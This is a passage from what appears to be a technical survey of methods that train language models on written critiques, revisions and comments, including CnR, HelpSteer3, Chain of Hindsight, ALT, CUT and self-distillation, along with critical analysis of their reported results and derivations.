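The full format beat training on revisions alone by 64.0% to 36.0%, so the improvement doesn't come only from the quality of the human revisions. Most of it seems to come from writing a draft first. Adding the critique won 54.0% of comparisons, but the standard error is about 2 points with at most 486 prompts, so the evidence that the critique helps is modest. The models that write a draft also generate at least twice as much text per prompt, so a fairer comparison would have sampled two answers from the revision-only model and kept the better one.

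However, the format without critiques still benefits from them indirectly, because the annotators based their revisions on the critiques. The 54.0% therefore measures only what the model gains from seeing and writing critiques, not any help they gave the annotators.

### Revising ChatGPT's answers

For the best-known result, Jin and colleagues trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model with 40 billion parameters, on all 1,000 records and had it revise ChatGPT's answers to 80 prompts. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers to the originals 56.6% of the time after one round of revision, 61.9% after two, and 65.9% after five. Human judges, who evaluated only the first round, preferred the revisions 58.2% of the time.

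With 80 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so the single-round result is uncertain by itself, although the human judges point in the same direction. The five-round result is clearer but depends entirely on GPT-4. The Falcon model also improved answers from Bard and Vicuna-13B, but not those from GPT-4.

Revisions helped with some of the eight types of prompt, including common-sense questions, general knowledge and role play, but not with code and mathematics, estimation problems or writing. These results are rough because there were only ten prompts of each type, but they fit the training data, which contained no code, mathematics or estimation problems. When revisions lost, it was usually because they were less detailed or less structured than ChatGPT's answers. In one case the model turned a numbered list of measures against a recession into a single paragraph and dropped most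 of the explanations.

Jin and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, though some users would prefer shorter ones, for example in a voice assistant. As the judge, GPT-4 may therefore have underrated some good revisions that were shorter. They didn't report the length of the revisions, so this bias could equally have favoured CnR on prompts where the model added text.

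Larger models revised better. After CnR training on 800 records, a model's revisions beat its answers from before that training 65.0% of the time for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 74.7% for GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and 81.6% for Falcon (40 billion). Earlier instruction training also mattered. Two versions of Falcon-40B learned from the same records, but one had previously trained on more and better instruction data. Its revisions of Vicuna-13B's answers won 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 53.1% for the other version's.

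### Critiques and pairwise comparisons

Jin and colleagues infer from these results that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from pairwise comparisons. Their experiment can't support this, because they did not train any model on comparisons. They measured how many records CnR needs, but not how many preference labels would produce the same improvement.

They also varied the number of records from 200 to 1,000. Revision quality improved strongly up to about 600 records and levelled off from 800. This shows where CnR plateaus, but another method might reach the same quality with fewer records or keep improving beyond that point. They did not plot the same curve for training on revisions alone, so it's unclear whether the critiques speed up learning.

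The early plateau may occur because a few hundred records are enough for a model to learn the procedure of criticising an answer and rewriting it, while its ability to do this well comes mainly from earlier training. The effects of model size and instruction data fit this explanation.

A CnR record also takes much more work than a preference label. It includes a score, a critique, a rewritten answer and a second person's review, and Jin and colleagues did not publish how long these took. For a fair test, one could use DPO to train a model on preference pairs from the same 1,000 records, since the annotator meant each revision to be better than the original. If CnR still did better, the critiques would be a likely reason.

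In *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared critiques, revisions and preferences on the same prompts. They also tried choosing one kind of feedback for each prompt based on its difficulty. This approach comes from a theory of education which holds that a student who can solve a problem alone benefits from brief guidance, while one who can't solve it even with help learns more from comparing possible solutions.

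They measured difficulty by perplexity, which is high when a model is unsure of its own answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of one tenth, it is 10. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since the explanation next to it fits the usual definition.)

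Yu and colleagues sorted the answers of Vicuna-7B to about 30,000 prompts into three equal groups. For the easy group, GPT-3.5 wrote a critique and Vicuna-7B revised its answer. For the medium group, GPT-3.5 wrote the revision. For the hard group, GPT-3.5 chose between the answer and one from the larger Vicuna-13B. They turned all three kinds of feedback into preference pairs and trained Vicuna-7B on them with RLHF or DPO. An independent reward model then scored the answers to 300 test prompts:

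| Feedback | Score after RLHF | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Critiques only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Revisions only | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Preferences only | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Assigned by difficulty | 1.11 | 1.39 |

With the same number of prompts, critiques did no better than preferences. This is only weak evidence against the inference that critiques are easier to learn from, because the feedback came from GPT-3.5 and the policy was trained on pairs of answers in which Vicuna-7B had tried to follow a critique, not on the critique itself.

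Assigning feedback by difficulty worked best, including when people compared the answers, but it's doubtful that difficulty is the reason. After RLHF, nearly all of the advantage came from summarisation. After DPO, each single kind of feedback left summaries with a lower score than the untrained model's, while the combination more than doubled that score. Yu and colleagues sorted the prompts for all three tasks together, so many summaries may have ended up in the same group, and the method would then have partly assigned feedback by task. A random mixture of the three kinds would be the natural control, but they compared the method only with versions that used one kind at a time. Each version used the same prompts, so the results show better quality from the same amount of data, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as needing less.

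### Writing critiques and following them

Jin and colleagues tested CnR's critiques and revisions separately on 551 flawed answers that GPT-4 wrote for the test, each with a description of the flaw. ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5. The best Falcon model's critiques scored 3.2 for covering the known flaw, and ChatGPT's own scored 3.7. Falcon's critiques were better on clarity (3.5) and completeness (3.4) than on correctness (2.9), probably because finding a factual error requires knowing the fact. When Falcon only had to follow a detailed critique, its revisions scored 4.90. Jin and colleagues conclude that future work should concentrate on writing critiques.

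The gap is probably real, but the scores are too high to be an accurate measure of how well the model follows critiques. In another test, revisions based on vague critiques, such as "There is a minor error in the response," still scored 4.89 for resolving the specific flaw. Either the flaws were easy to fix once the model was told they existed, or ChatGPT was a lenient judge.

Some of the reference descriptions are also doubtful. One marks an answer about photosynthesis as wrong for giving six molecules of water, which is the number in the usual summary equation. Another criticises an answer on climate change and farming for a closing passage that isn't in the printed answer. Jiang and colleagues found that models often fail to follow even accurate critiques on harder problems. In their experiments, comments from a stronger model also helped more than the solver's own, even though both models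 had the correct answer, so writing a useful critique takes more than knowing the solution.

Newer models still miss errors that a comment would reveal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult prompts. One kind of error was the omission of a crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deleted all of them. When asked to improve the answers, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with one. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with one. A comment therefore helps a strong model much less than a weak one on errors of this kind.

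The study also suggests caution in using AI models to judge revisions. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when given the comment, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. Such a judge can miss the very improvements that required a critique.

Learning to write critiques can also improve a model's own answers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write only a critique, given a question and a possibly wrong answer. They used 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, mostly on mathematics and science. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. Training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%, so the length of the critiques doesn't explain the lead.

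This is better evidence for critiques than Jin and colleagues' experiment, because the two versions had the same questions, the same number of records and the same teacher. But it compares critiques with demonstrations, and GPT-4o was much better at mathematics than the student model, so human critiques might not have the same effect. Other researchers train the critic with reinforcement learning. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses a separate critique model and rewards it for judging correctly whether an answer is right and for writing comments that help improve the answer.

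### Human comments and edits on a larger scale

NVIDIA's researchers divided the work in the same way for *HelpSteer3*, but with far more human data. Their dataset contains comments on 81,642 answers, up to three for each, and human edits of 14,461 answers. The prompts cover general questions, science, languages other than English, and code tasks, which Jin and colleagues lacked. Each comment is 2 to 10 sentences long and begins by rating the answer on a scale from not helpful to perfectly helpful.

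The comments vary in quality. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset card includes three comments on a JavaScript program that should reverse a text in a particular way and accept at most 20 words. One annotator considered the code fully correct, another objected to the letter it inserts, and the third wrongly complained that it doesn't reverse the words or limit their number. A model that imitates comments like these can learn to report faults that don't exist.

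The researchers trained two models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one to write comments on answers and the other to edit an answer using up to three comments. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. The researchers suspect the training loss caused this, because human editors leave most of a text as it is, so copying predicts most tokens correctly. They then used 3,274 further examples to train a reward model to score good edits above both unchanged answers and edits that ignored the comments. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the copying.

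The system was tested on answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, and parts of the system were replaced to see what each contributed. AlpacaEval has fairly easy prompts, while Arena Hard has difficult ones. The 95% confidence intervals for Arena Hard are about ±1.5 points.

| System | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron comments on and edits its own answers | 64.6 | 84.6 |
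| Trained comment model, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Editing model trained without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Both trained models, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Both trained models | 62.8 | 87.0 |

On easy prompts, the editing model that was never given comments performed best. On difficult prompts, the system scored higher with comments (86.4) than without them (84.5), before any reinforcement learning. The differences on Arena Hard are close to the margin of error, but they suggest that comments are worth collecting mainly for tasks where the model doesn't identify by itself what to improve. Training the editing model also improved results more than training the comment model, whereas Jin and colleagues' scores would suggest the opposite.

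*Constitutional AI* (2022) had earlier produced a similar result without human comments at this step. A model criticised its own answers to provocative prompts using 16 written principles and revised them, and a pretrained model was then trained on the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. They made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models.

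Generating more text widened the system's lead. With eight first answers per prompt and many comments on each, it scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Choosing the best of 16 answers without any comments took about as much computation and scored 88.5. The headline result of 92.7 was above those of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 in March 2025, but it isn't comparable with the 88.5 because it also used a newer model to select the final answer. In a small human evaluation of the scaled-up system, evaluators judged its answers better than the originals on 16 prompts, about equal on 21 and worse on 7.

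The improved answers can also serve as training data, which Jin and colleagues had suggested but not tried. NVIDIA's researchers ran the scaled-up system on about 22,600 prompts and fine-tuned models on the results. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, even though it writes no comments or edits when it answers. Much of this gain probably comes from imitating Nemotron, which wrote the first answers and already scored 85.0. Nemotron's own rise from 85.0 to 88.4 is a better measure of what the system added, although it also includes the effect of selecting the best of several answers.

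*HelpSteer3* shows that human comments and edits are useful at scale, but not how many are necessary. It reports no results for smaller amounts of data, and it uses more than 80 times as many criticised answers as Jin and colleagues did.

### Learning to predict a teacher's critiques

Klissarov and colleagues used no human comments. In their mathematics dialogues, the teacher and student can be the same model, because the teacher's only advantage is seeing the solution. They instructed the teacher to guide the student without revealing the answer, and in checks it revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

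This training also helped the student on tasks without a teacher. Klissarov and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten such tasks, each with several turns, including poker, mazes and word puzzles. The training raised its average score from 46.9 to 51.7, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left it at 46.5. Most of the gain came from a few tasks. The score rose from 53 to 72 for grouping related words and from 75 to 87.5 for mazes, but fell from 21.3 to 18.7 for editing code.

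In a further experiment, the student also learned to predict the teacher's comments. The teacher has the solution $k$ in its prompt and samples a comment $f$ from $\pi_T(f \mid h, k)$, where $h$ is the conversation so far. The student is trained to increase $\pi_\theta(f \mid h)$ without seeing $k$. To do this well, it must locate the mistake from the attempt alone. This resembles Weston's forward prediction (2016), but this student can also act on the comments it predicts.

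After this training, the model could criticise and correct its own attempts without seeing a solution. It even did better this way than in conversation with a teacher that had the solution. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the teacher's comments during training keep the model from reinforcing its own errors when it later criticises itself.

Their method needs no human critiques, but it needs problems with known solutions, both to inform the teacher and to check the answers. A short story or a piece of advice has no such solution, so a person would have to provide the knowledge that the teacher otherwise gets from it.

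## Training with the comment kept in the prompt

ILF and CnR both train on revisions. A developer can also use comments without revisions, by training the model to produce the answer that each comment describes. For example, the program that ignores the sign of its numbers is a bad solution, but it fits the comment "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The developer can put the task and this comment in the prompt and train the model to write the faulty program. Other training examples pair a correct program with praise. Once the model has learned which answers go with which comments, the developer puts praise in the prompt and asks for an answer that fits it.

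This approach can use every answer that has a comment, good or bad, and needs neither a revising model nor a selector. It reverses Weston's forward prediction, in which the model sees an answer and predicts the comment. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already tried the same idea with numerical rewards instead of comments. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model learns which actions led to which total reward, and the user then asks it for actions that lead to a high total.

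### Good and bad answers in one sequence

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers into one training text. In their example, the text begins by asking how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old. It continues with "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and an excellent one. The model can see the first answer while it learns to write the second, so it can learn what separates them. If $z$ is the whole text, the loss is

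$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens of an answer and 0 for the words of feedback. The two answers are often similar, and a model could do well by copying the first. Liu and colleagues therefore hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. At test time the prompt contains "Good" and the model continues from there.

Liu and colleagues generated the feedback from existing preference data using templates such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", so it is not free-form. RLHF can learn from the same human judgements, so the comparison tests how well each method uses them. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, 75 hired evaluators preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries 45.3% of the time and RLHF's 30.8%, with ties making up the rest. On dialogues the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight also beat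 a version trained on one labelled answer at a time, by 42.3% to 29.6% on summaries, which suggests that the contrast between the two answers helps.

The wording of the feedback contributed much less. When evaluators compared the full Chain of Hindsight method with a version that used only binary feedback, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties, and the full method won 15.1% and lost 10.6%. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest models and outperformed it only on larger ones.

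### Short phrases in place of scores

Chain of Hindsight learns from a fixed collection of answers. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, let the model produce new ones. Their method, ALT, repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A feedback provider, such as a reward model, attaches a phrase to each answer. For summaries, the phrases are "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible".
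3. The policy trains to produce each answer with its phrase in front of the prompt.
4. In the next round, the policy writes its answers with the best phrase in the prompt, and the provider labels them afresh.

At test time the best phrase stays in the prompt. The loss for a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a phrase $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f) + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)\big) - \alpha \, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f)\big)$$

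The second term, the KL term, keeps the policy near the starting model $\pi_0$. The third rewards entropy $H$, which measures how varied the answers are. Abadal Lloret and colleagues needed the KL term to stop a toxicity model from writing gibberish, but dropped it for summaries and dialogue.

On Reddit summaries, ALT used about 19,000 training prompts and matched a PPO model trained on 116,000. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries in 50% of comparisons, although they were about a third shorter. The claim that ALT matches PPO with 20% of the samples is based on this result, but "samples" here means prompts. ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and trained on ten of each 96. It also did not reduce the number of human judgements needed, because the feedback phrases came from a reward model already trained on human preference labels.

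ALT also reduced toxicity. The most toxic of its 25 continuations scored 0.082 on average, 62% lower than PPO's 0.218. But PPO's score comes from an earlier paper, and Google's Perspective API, which supplies the scores, had changed since. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark, another older model, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell in proportion, ALT's would be about 50% lower.

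Like ALT, Quark sorts answers into five levels of reward, but it marks them with newly added tokens that mean nothing to the model at first. Quark's summaries won only 36% of comparisons with PPO. ALT's five phrases carry no more information than the five tokens, at most 2.3 bits, so ALT's advantage over Quark presumably comes from what the model already knows about a word like "Excellent". Tayal and colleagues class ALT among the methods that preserve critiques in full, but that description doesn't fit its successful versions.

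When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote unrestricted comments on the summaries instead, ALT failed. The trained model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one and 33% with PPO. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect this caused the failure. Its feedback had been useful in their dialogue experiment, where it chose from four fixed phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful".

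### Why the trained model is a posterior

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the approach a mathematical basis and apply it to less restricted comments. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

Suppose that the starting model writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and that the commenter then responds with comment $f$ with probability $p(f \mid x, y)$. The pair occurs with the product of these probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of answers behind a given comment is

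$$P(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x) \, p(f \mid x, y')}$$

This is a posterior distribution, which weights the model's original probability of writing each answer by how likely that answer is to draw the comment. Suppose the model solves a task in 20 of 100 attempts, and a reviewer praises 90% of the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones. The reviewer praises 18 correct programs and 4 faulty ones, so a model that samples from the posterior for praise is right about 82% of the time.

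Nobody can sample from the posterior directly, because the comment arrives only after the answer is complete. The model can learn to approximate it, though. As with ILF, minimising the KL divergence from the target means maximising a log-likelihood, here averaged over comments:

$$\mathbb{E}_{f} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x, f)} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \, \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)} \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)\big]$$

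The two sides are equal because drawing a comment and then the answer it responds to gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing an answer and then a comment on it. The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the answers in the collected triples of prompt, answer and comment, so ordinary fine-tuning on those triples minimises the divergence. With enough data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning recovers the posterior over answers for every comment that can occur in the data.

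For a praising comment $f^+$, the same posterior solves the penalised RLHF problem with $\log p(f^+ \mid x, y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Reinforcement learning would require calculating this probability for each answer, which is impossible when a person writes the comments. Maximum likelihood training avoids this calculation because it requires only the comments.

### Repeating the step with fresh comments

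Training on a fixed set of triples is the first of two stages. The second, online bootstrapping, resembles ALT's loop. The policy answers with a praising comment in its prompt, the commenter writes a new comment on each answer, and the policy trains on the answer with the new comment. If the prompt contained "correct and clear" but the answer was wrong, the new comment marks it as wrong, so the policy learns not to associate that answer with praise.

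In the ideal case, with one fixed praising comment, each round multiplies the answer's probability by the chance of praise again:

$$\pi_n(y \mid x, f^+) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, p(f^+ \mid x, y)^n$$

In the programming example, a second application raises the share of correct programs from 82% to about 99%. Applying the method $n$ times has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to $1/n$ in the RLHF objective, so later rounds also amplify any mistaken preference the commenter has. Luo and colleagues saw something like this when the praise mentioned conciseness. Answers became shorter each round and training became unstable, until the researchers removed comments about length.

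In the experiments, GPT-5-nano commented on answers by Qwen2.5-7B. At test time, the prompt contained a comment drawn at random from a pool of positive ones. The two baselines were fine-tuning on correct answers only and GRPO with GPT-5-nano's scores as the reward.

| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
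| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The complete method matches the best version of GRPO but does not clearly beat it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from comments without converting them to numbers, but not that the model learns more from comments than from numbers. Part of the reason is that GPT-5-nano's instructions allowed it to describe the reasoning as sound, incomplete or verbose, but not to state where an answer went wrong or how to improve it. It also saw the correct final answer, so its comments gave much the same information as checking whether the answer was correct.

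The method also used many comments. Accuracy in mathematics peaked within 30 steps, but each step used 8,192 newly commented answers, for a total of about 246,000 comments. At three minutes each, people would need about 12,000 hours to write them. Comments that are quicker to write might be enough, since training on a simulated user's short, subjective reactions gave 32.8% in mathematics, compared with 35.3% for a simulated professional reviewer's comments under the same settings. Critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the comments, reached only 9.1% with the simulated user's vague comments.

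### Lowering the tokens a comment speaks against

These methods treat the comment as a goal and, as *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, do not use it to work out which parts of a bad answer were at fault. Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), which Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasons to Reject?*, does. It runs the same faulty answer through the model twice, once with the real criticism $f^-$ in the prompt and once with false praise $f^+$. A token that is much more probable under the criticism is probably one that the criticism is about. CUT flags token $y_t$ if

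$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^-, y_{<t}) > \lambda \, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^+, y_{<t})$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1.1 or 1.2. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest city." The criticism reads, "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra." With invented probabilities and $\lambda = 1.2$, the test gives:

| Word | Probability with criticism | Probability with false praise | Threshold (praise × 1.2) | Flagged |
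|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | 0.95 for each word | 0.95 for each word | 1.14 | No |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Yes |
| its | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 | No |
| largest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Yes |
| city | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.15 | No |

"Sydney" is rightly flagged. "Largest" is flagged even though it is true, because the criticism repeats the word and so makes it more probable. Setting $\lambda = 1.3$ would no longer flag "largest" but would still flag "Sydney". However, a higher threshold also misses more real errors.

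For an answer of $N$ tokens with the set $U$ of flagged ones, the first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \notin U} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in U} \alpha \, \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f^-, y_{<t})^{\gamma} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The first sum raises the probability of the unflagged tokens, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second lowers the probability of the flagged tokens, more strongly the more probable they are under the criticism. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.40 without the comment and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the token adds $-0.60 \log 0.60 \approx 0.31$ to the bracketed sum after the change of sign. Lowering its probability to 0.10 reduces this to 0.06. Nothing in the loss raises the probability of "Canberra", so CUT uses the comment to find the error but does not use the correction in the comment.

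A second part of the loss trains the model to write satisfactory answers when the prompt contains no comment and faulty ones when it contains the criticism. At test time, the prompt contains only the instruction, so the user doesn't have to ask for a good answer.

Xu, Cai and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters on 1,317 existing comments. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' answers on AlpacaEval with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

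| Training | Wins, starting from the base model | Wins, starting from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| Predicting the comment | 7.1% | 33.2% |
| Writing the answer with its comment in the prompt | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| Imitating revisions (ILF) | 4.0% | 79.3% |
| DPO on original and revised answers | 3.1% | 83.2% |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% |

The improvement is large for so few comments, but the baselines were at a disadvantage. The base model could barely follow instructions, so it wrote few good revisions for ILF to train on. The training set also contained no satisfactory answers with praise, so a model trained on it couldn't learn what praise looks like. The table is therefore weak evidence against keeping the comment in the prompt.

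Xu, Cai and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO on answers to 1,000 instructions, and CUT scored 38 and 23 points higher on AlpacaEval with two starting models. DPO did slightly better on two multiple-choice tests. Some of CUT's lead may reflect a judge's bias toward longer answers. When asked how US states got their names, the DPO model gave two examples and the CUT model listed 50. CUT had less room to improve stronger chat models, and it raised Llama 3 8B from 93.8% to 94.1%.

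The quality of the comments mattered more than whether they were about the model's own answers. Training the chat model on four rounds of GPT-4 comments on its own answers, with 1,000 comments per round, brought it to 91.7%, only a point above the result from the 1,317 existing comments. Training failed altogether when it penalised every token of a faulty answer instead of only the flagged ones.

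### Mixed comments, unfamiliar praise and the test-time prompt

Real comments often mix praise and criticism. Luo and colleagues hope that a model can combine the good parts, learning from programs described as "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" to write one that is correct and fast. In their own test, however, the policy reproduced the fault along with the good qualities, as the posterior implies it should. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, when its prompt contained only praise. When the comment described the answer as correct and clear but with "superfluous code", accuracy fell to 53.9%, and the share of answers containing code rose from 22.7% to 74.3%.

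CUT has a different problem with praise, because its token test is designed for comments about faults. It did badly when Xu, Cai and colleagues first tried it with the comments in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of GPT-4 judgements, because those comments mostly describe strengths. For the comparison with DPO, they had GPT-4 write new, critical comments. The method therefore depends on how the commenter was instructed, which makes it hard to apply to comments people write for other purposes.

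Asking for praise that rarely or never occurred in training is also risky. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on a high reward works if the data include that reward often enough and actions have nearly predictable results. They bound the shortfall between the reward requested and the reward obtained by

$$\epsilon \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\Big) H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that an action turns out differently than expected, $\alpha$ is the probability of the requested reward in the data and $H$ is the number of steps. The rarer the reward, the weaker the guarantee.

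One of their examples is easy to adapt to comments. Suppose a careful answer always gets "good", while a reckless one gets "brilliant" one time in ten and "wrong" otherwise. A model that has learned the posterior perfectly will give the reckless answer whenever it is prompted with "brilliant", because the careful answer never got that comment, and more data will not change this. Luo and colleagues avoid unfamiliar wording by taking the test-time comment from praise the commenter wrote, but this doesn't remove the problem of praise for lucky answers.

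Finally, the benefit depends on what the prompt contains at test time. When the prompt included a comment describing the answer as incoherent and incomplete, Luo and colleagues' policy solved 17.1% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% to 78% whichever comment was in the prompt. Luo and colleagues treat their policy's responsiveness to the comment as evidence of control. It is, but it is also a weakness related to sycophancy, because the policy does worse when the prompt contains a negative comment.

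The dependence remains at much larger scale. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the quality of training documents and placed its verdicts in front of them, from pretraining onwards. Most runs used a short label such as "high", but full critiques scored 2.6 points higher on average than other forms of feedback. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, labelling the mathematics and code documents raised the average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. In tests on mathematics and code, continued training with labels reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for judging. But when the label was left out at test time, the model did about as well as one trained without labels. For full critiques, they had a language model study examples from the training data and write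 new critiques describing a high-quality answer, so the method still requires finding the right words for the prompt. CUT avoids this step, as does self-distillation, which also compares the model with and without the comment.

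## Distilling the effect of a comment back into the model

In self-distillation, a model with the comment in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model without the comment is the student, which learns to imitate the teacher. Both can use the same weights because only their prompts need to differ.

### From fixed instructions to a single comment

The idea began with fixed instructions. Suppose a developer puts a page of guidance $c$ in front of every request. The guidance improves the answers, but the model has to process it again each time. Context distillation transfers its effect to the weights. The original model $\pi_0$ answers requests with the guidance in its prompt, and a copy learns to give the same answers without it:

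$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

As with ILF, ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled answers minimises this divergence. Song and colleagues trace the approach to Askell and colleagues, who used it for alignment in 2021, and Snell and colleagues, who used it for instruction following in 2022. The same technique can build grading instructions into a model that scores answers.

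A comment on one answer, such as "Don't include n" for a particular program, is harder to distil than guidance such as "be polite", which applies to every request. The teacher needs a different prompt for each training example, and what the student learns from these examples must also improve its answers to requests nobody has commented on.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026, uses the teacher only to reassess what the student wrote. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Training on this example takes three steps:

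1. The student, Qwen3-8B, answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives the comment "Don't include n."
2. The teacher, which is the same model with the comment in its prompt, calculates how probable it finds each token of the existing answer and the alternatives at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher and the student agree on most tokens of this answer but disagree around the upper limit of the range, where the mistake is. CUT finds faulty tokens in a similar way but only lowers their probability, while SDPO also raises the probability of alternatives that the teacher rates as more likely.

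In reinforcement learning, an advantage measures how much better an action is than expected. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, based on the reward for the whole answer. SDPO gives each candidate token $v$ at position $t$ its own:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the comment. The advantage is positive if the comment makes the token more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. With invented probabilities for what follows `range(1, n`:

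| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | -1.50 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |

### Why imitation and reinforcement learning coincide

SDPO can be described as imitation or as reinforcement learning. As imitation, it minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, summed over the positions in the student's own answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

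This direction, with the student first, is called reverse KL. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the comment. It also treats the tokens before each position as fixed.

Write $p(v)$ for the student's probabilities at one position and $q(v)$ for the teacher's. By the product rule, the gradient of the divergence is

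$$\nabla \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \nabla p(v) \, \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v p(v) \, \nabla \log p(v)$$

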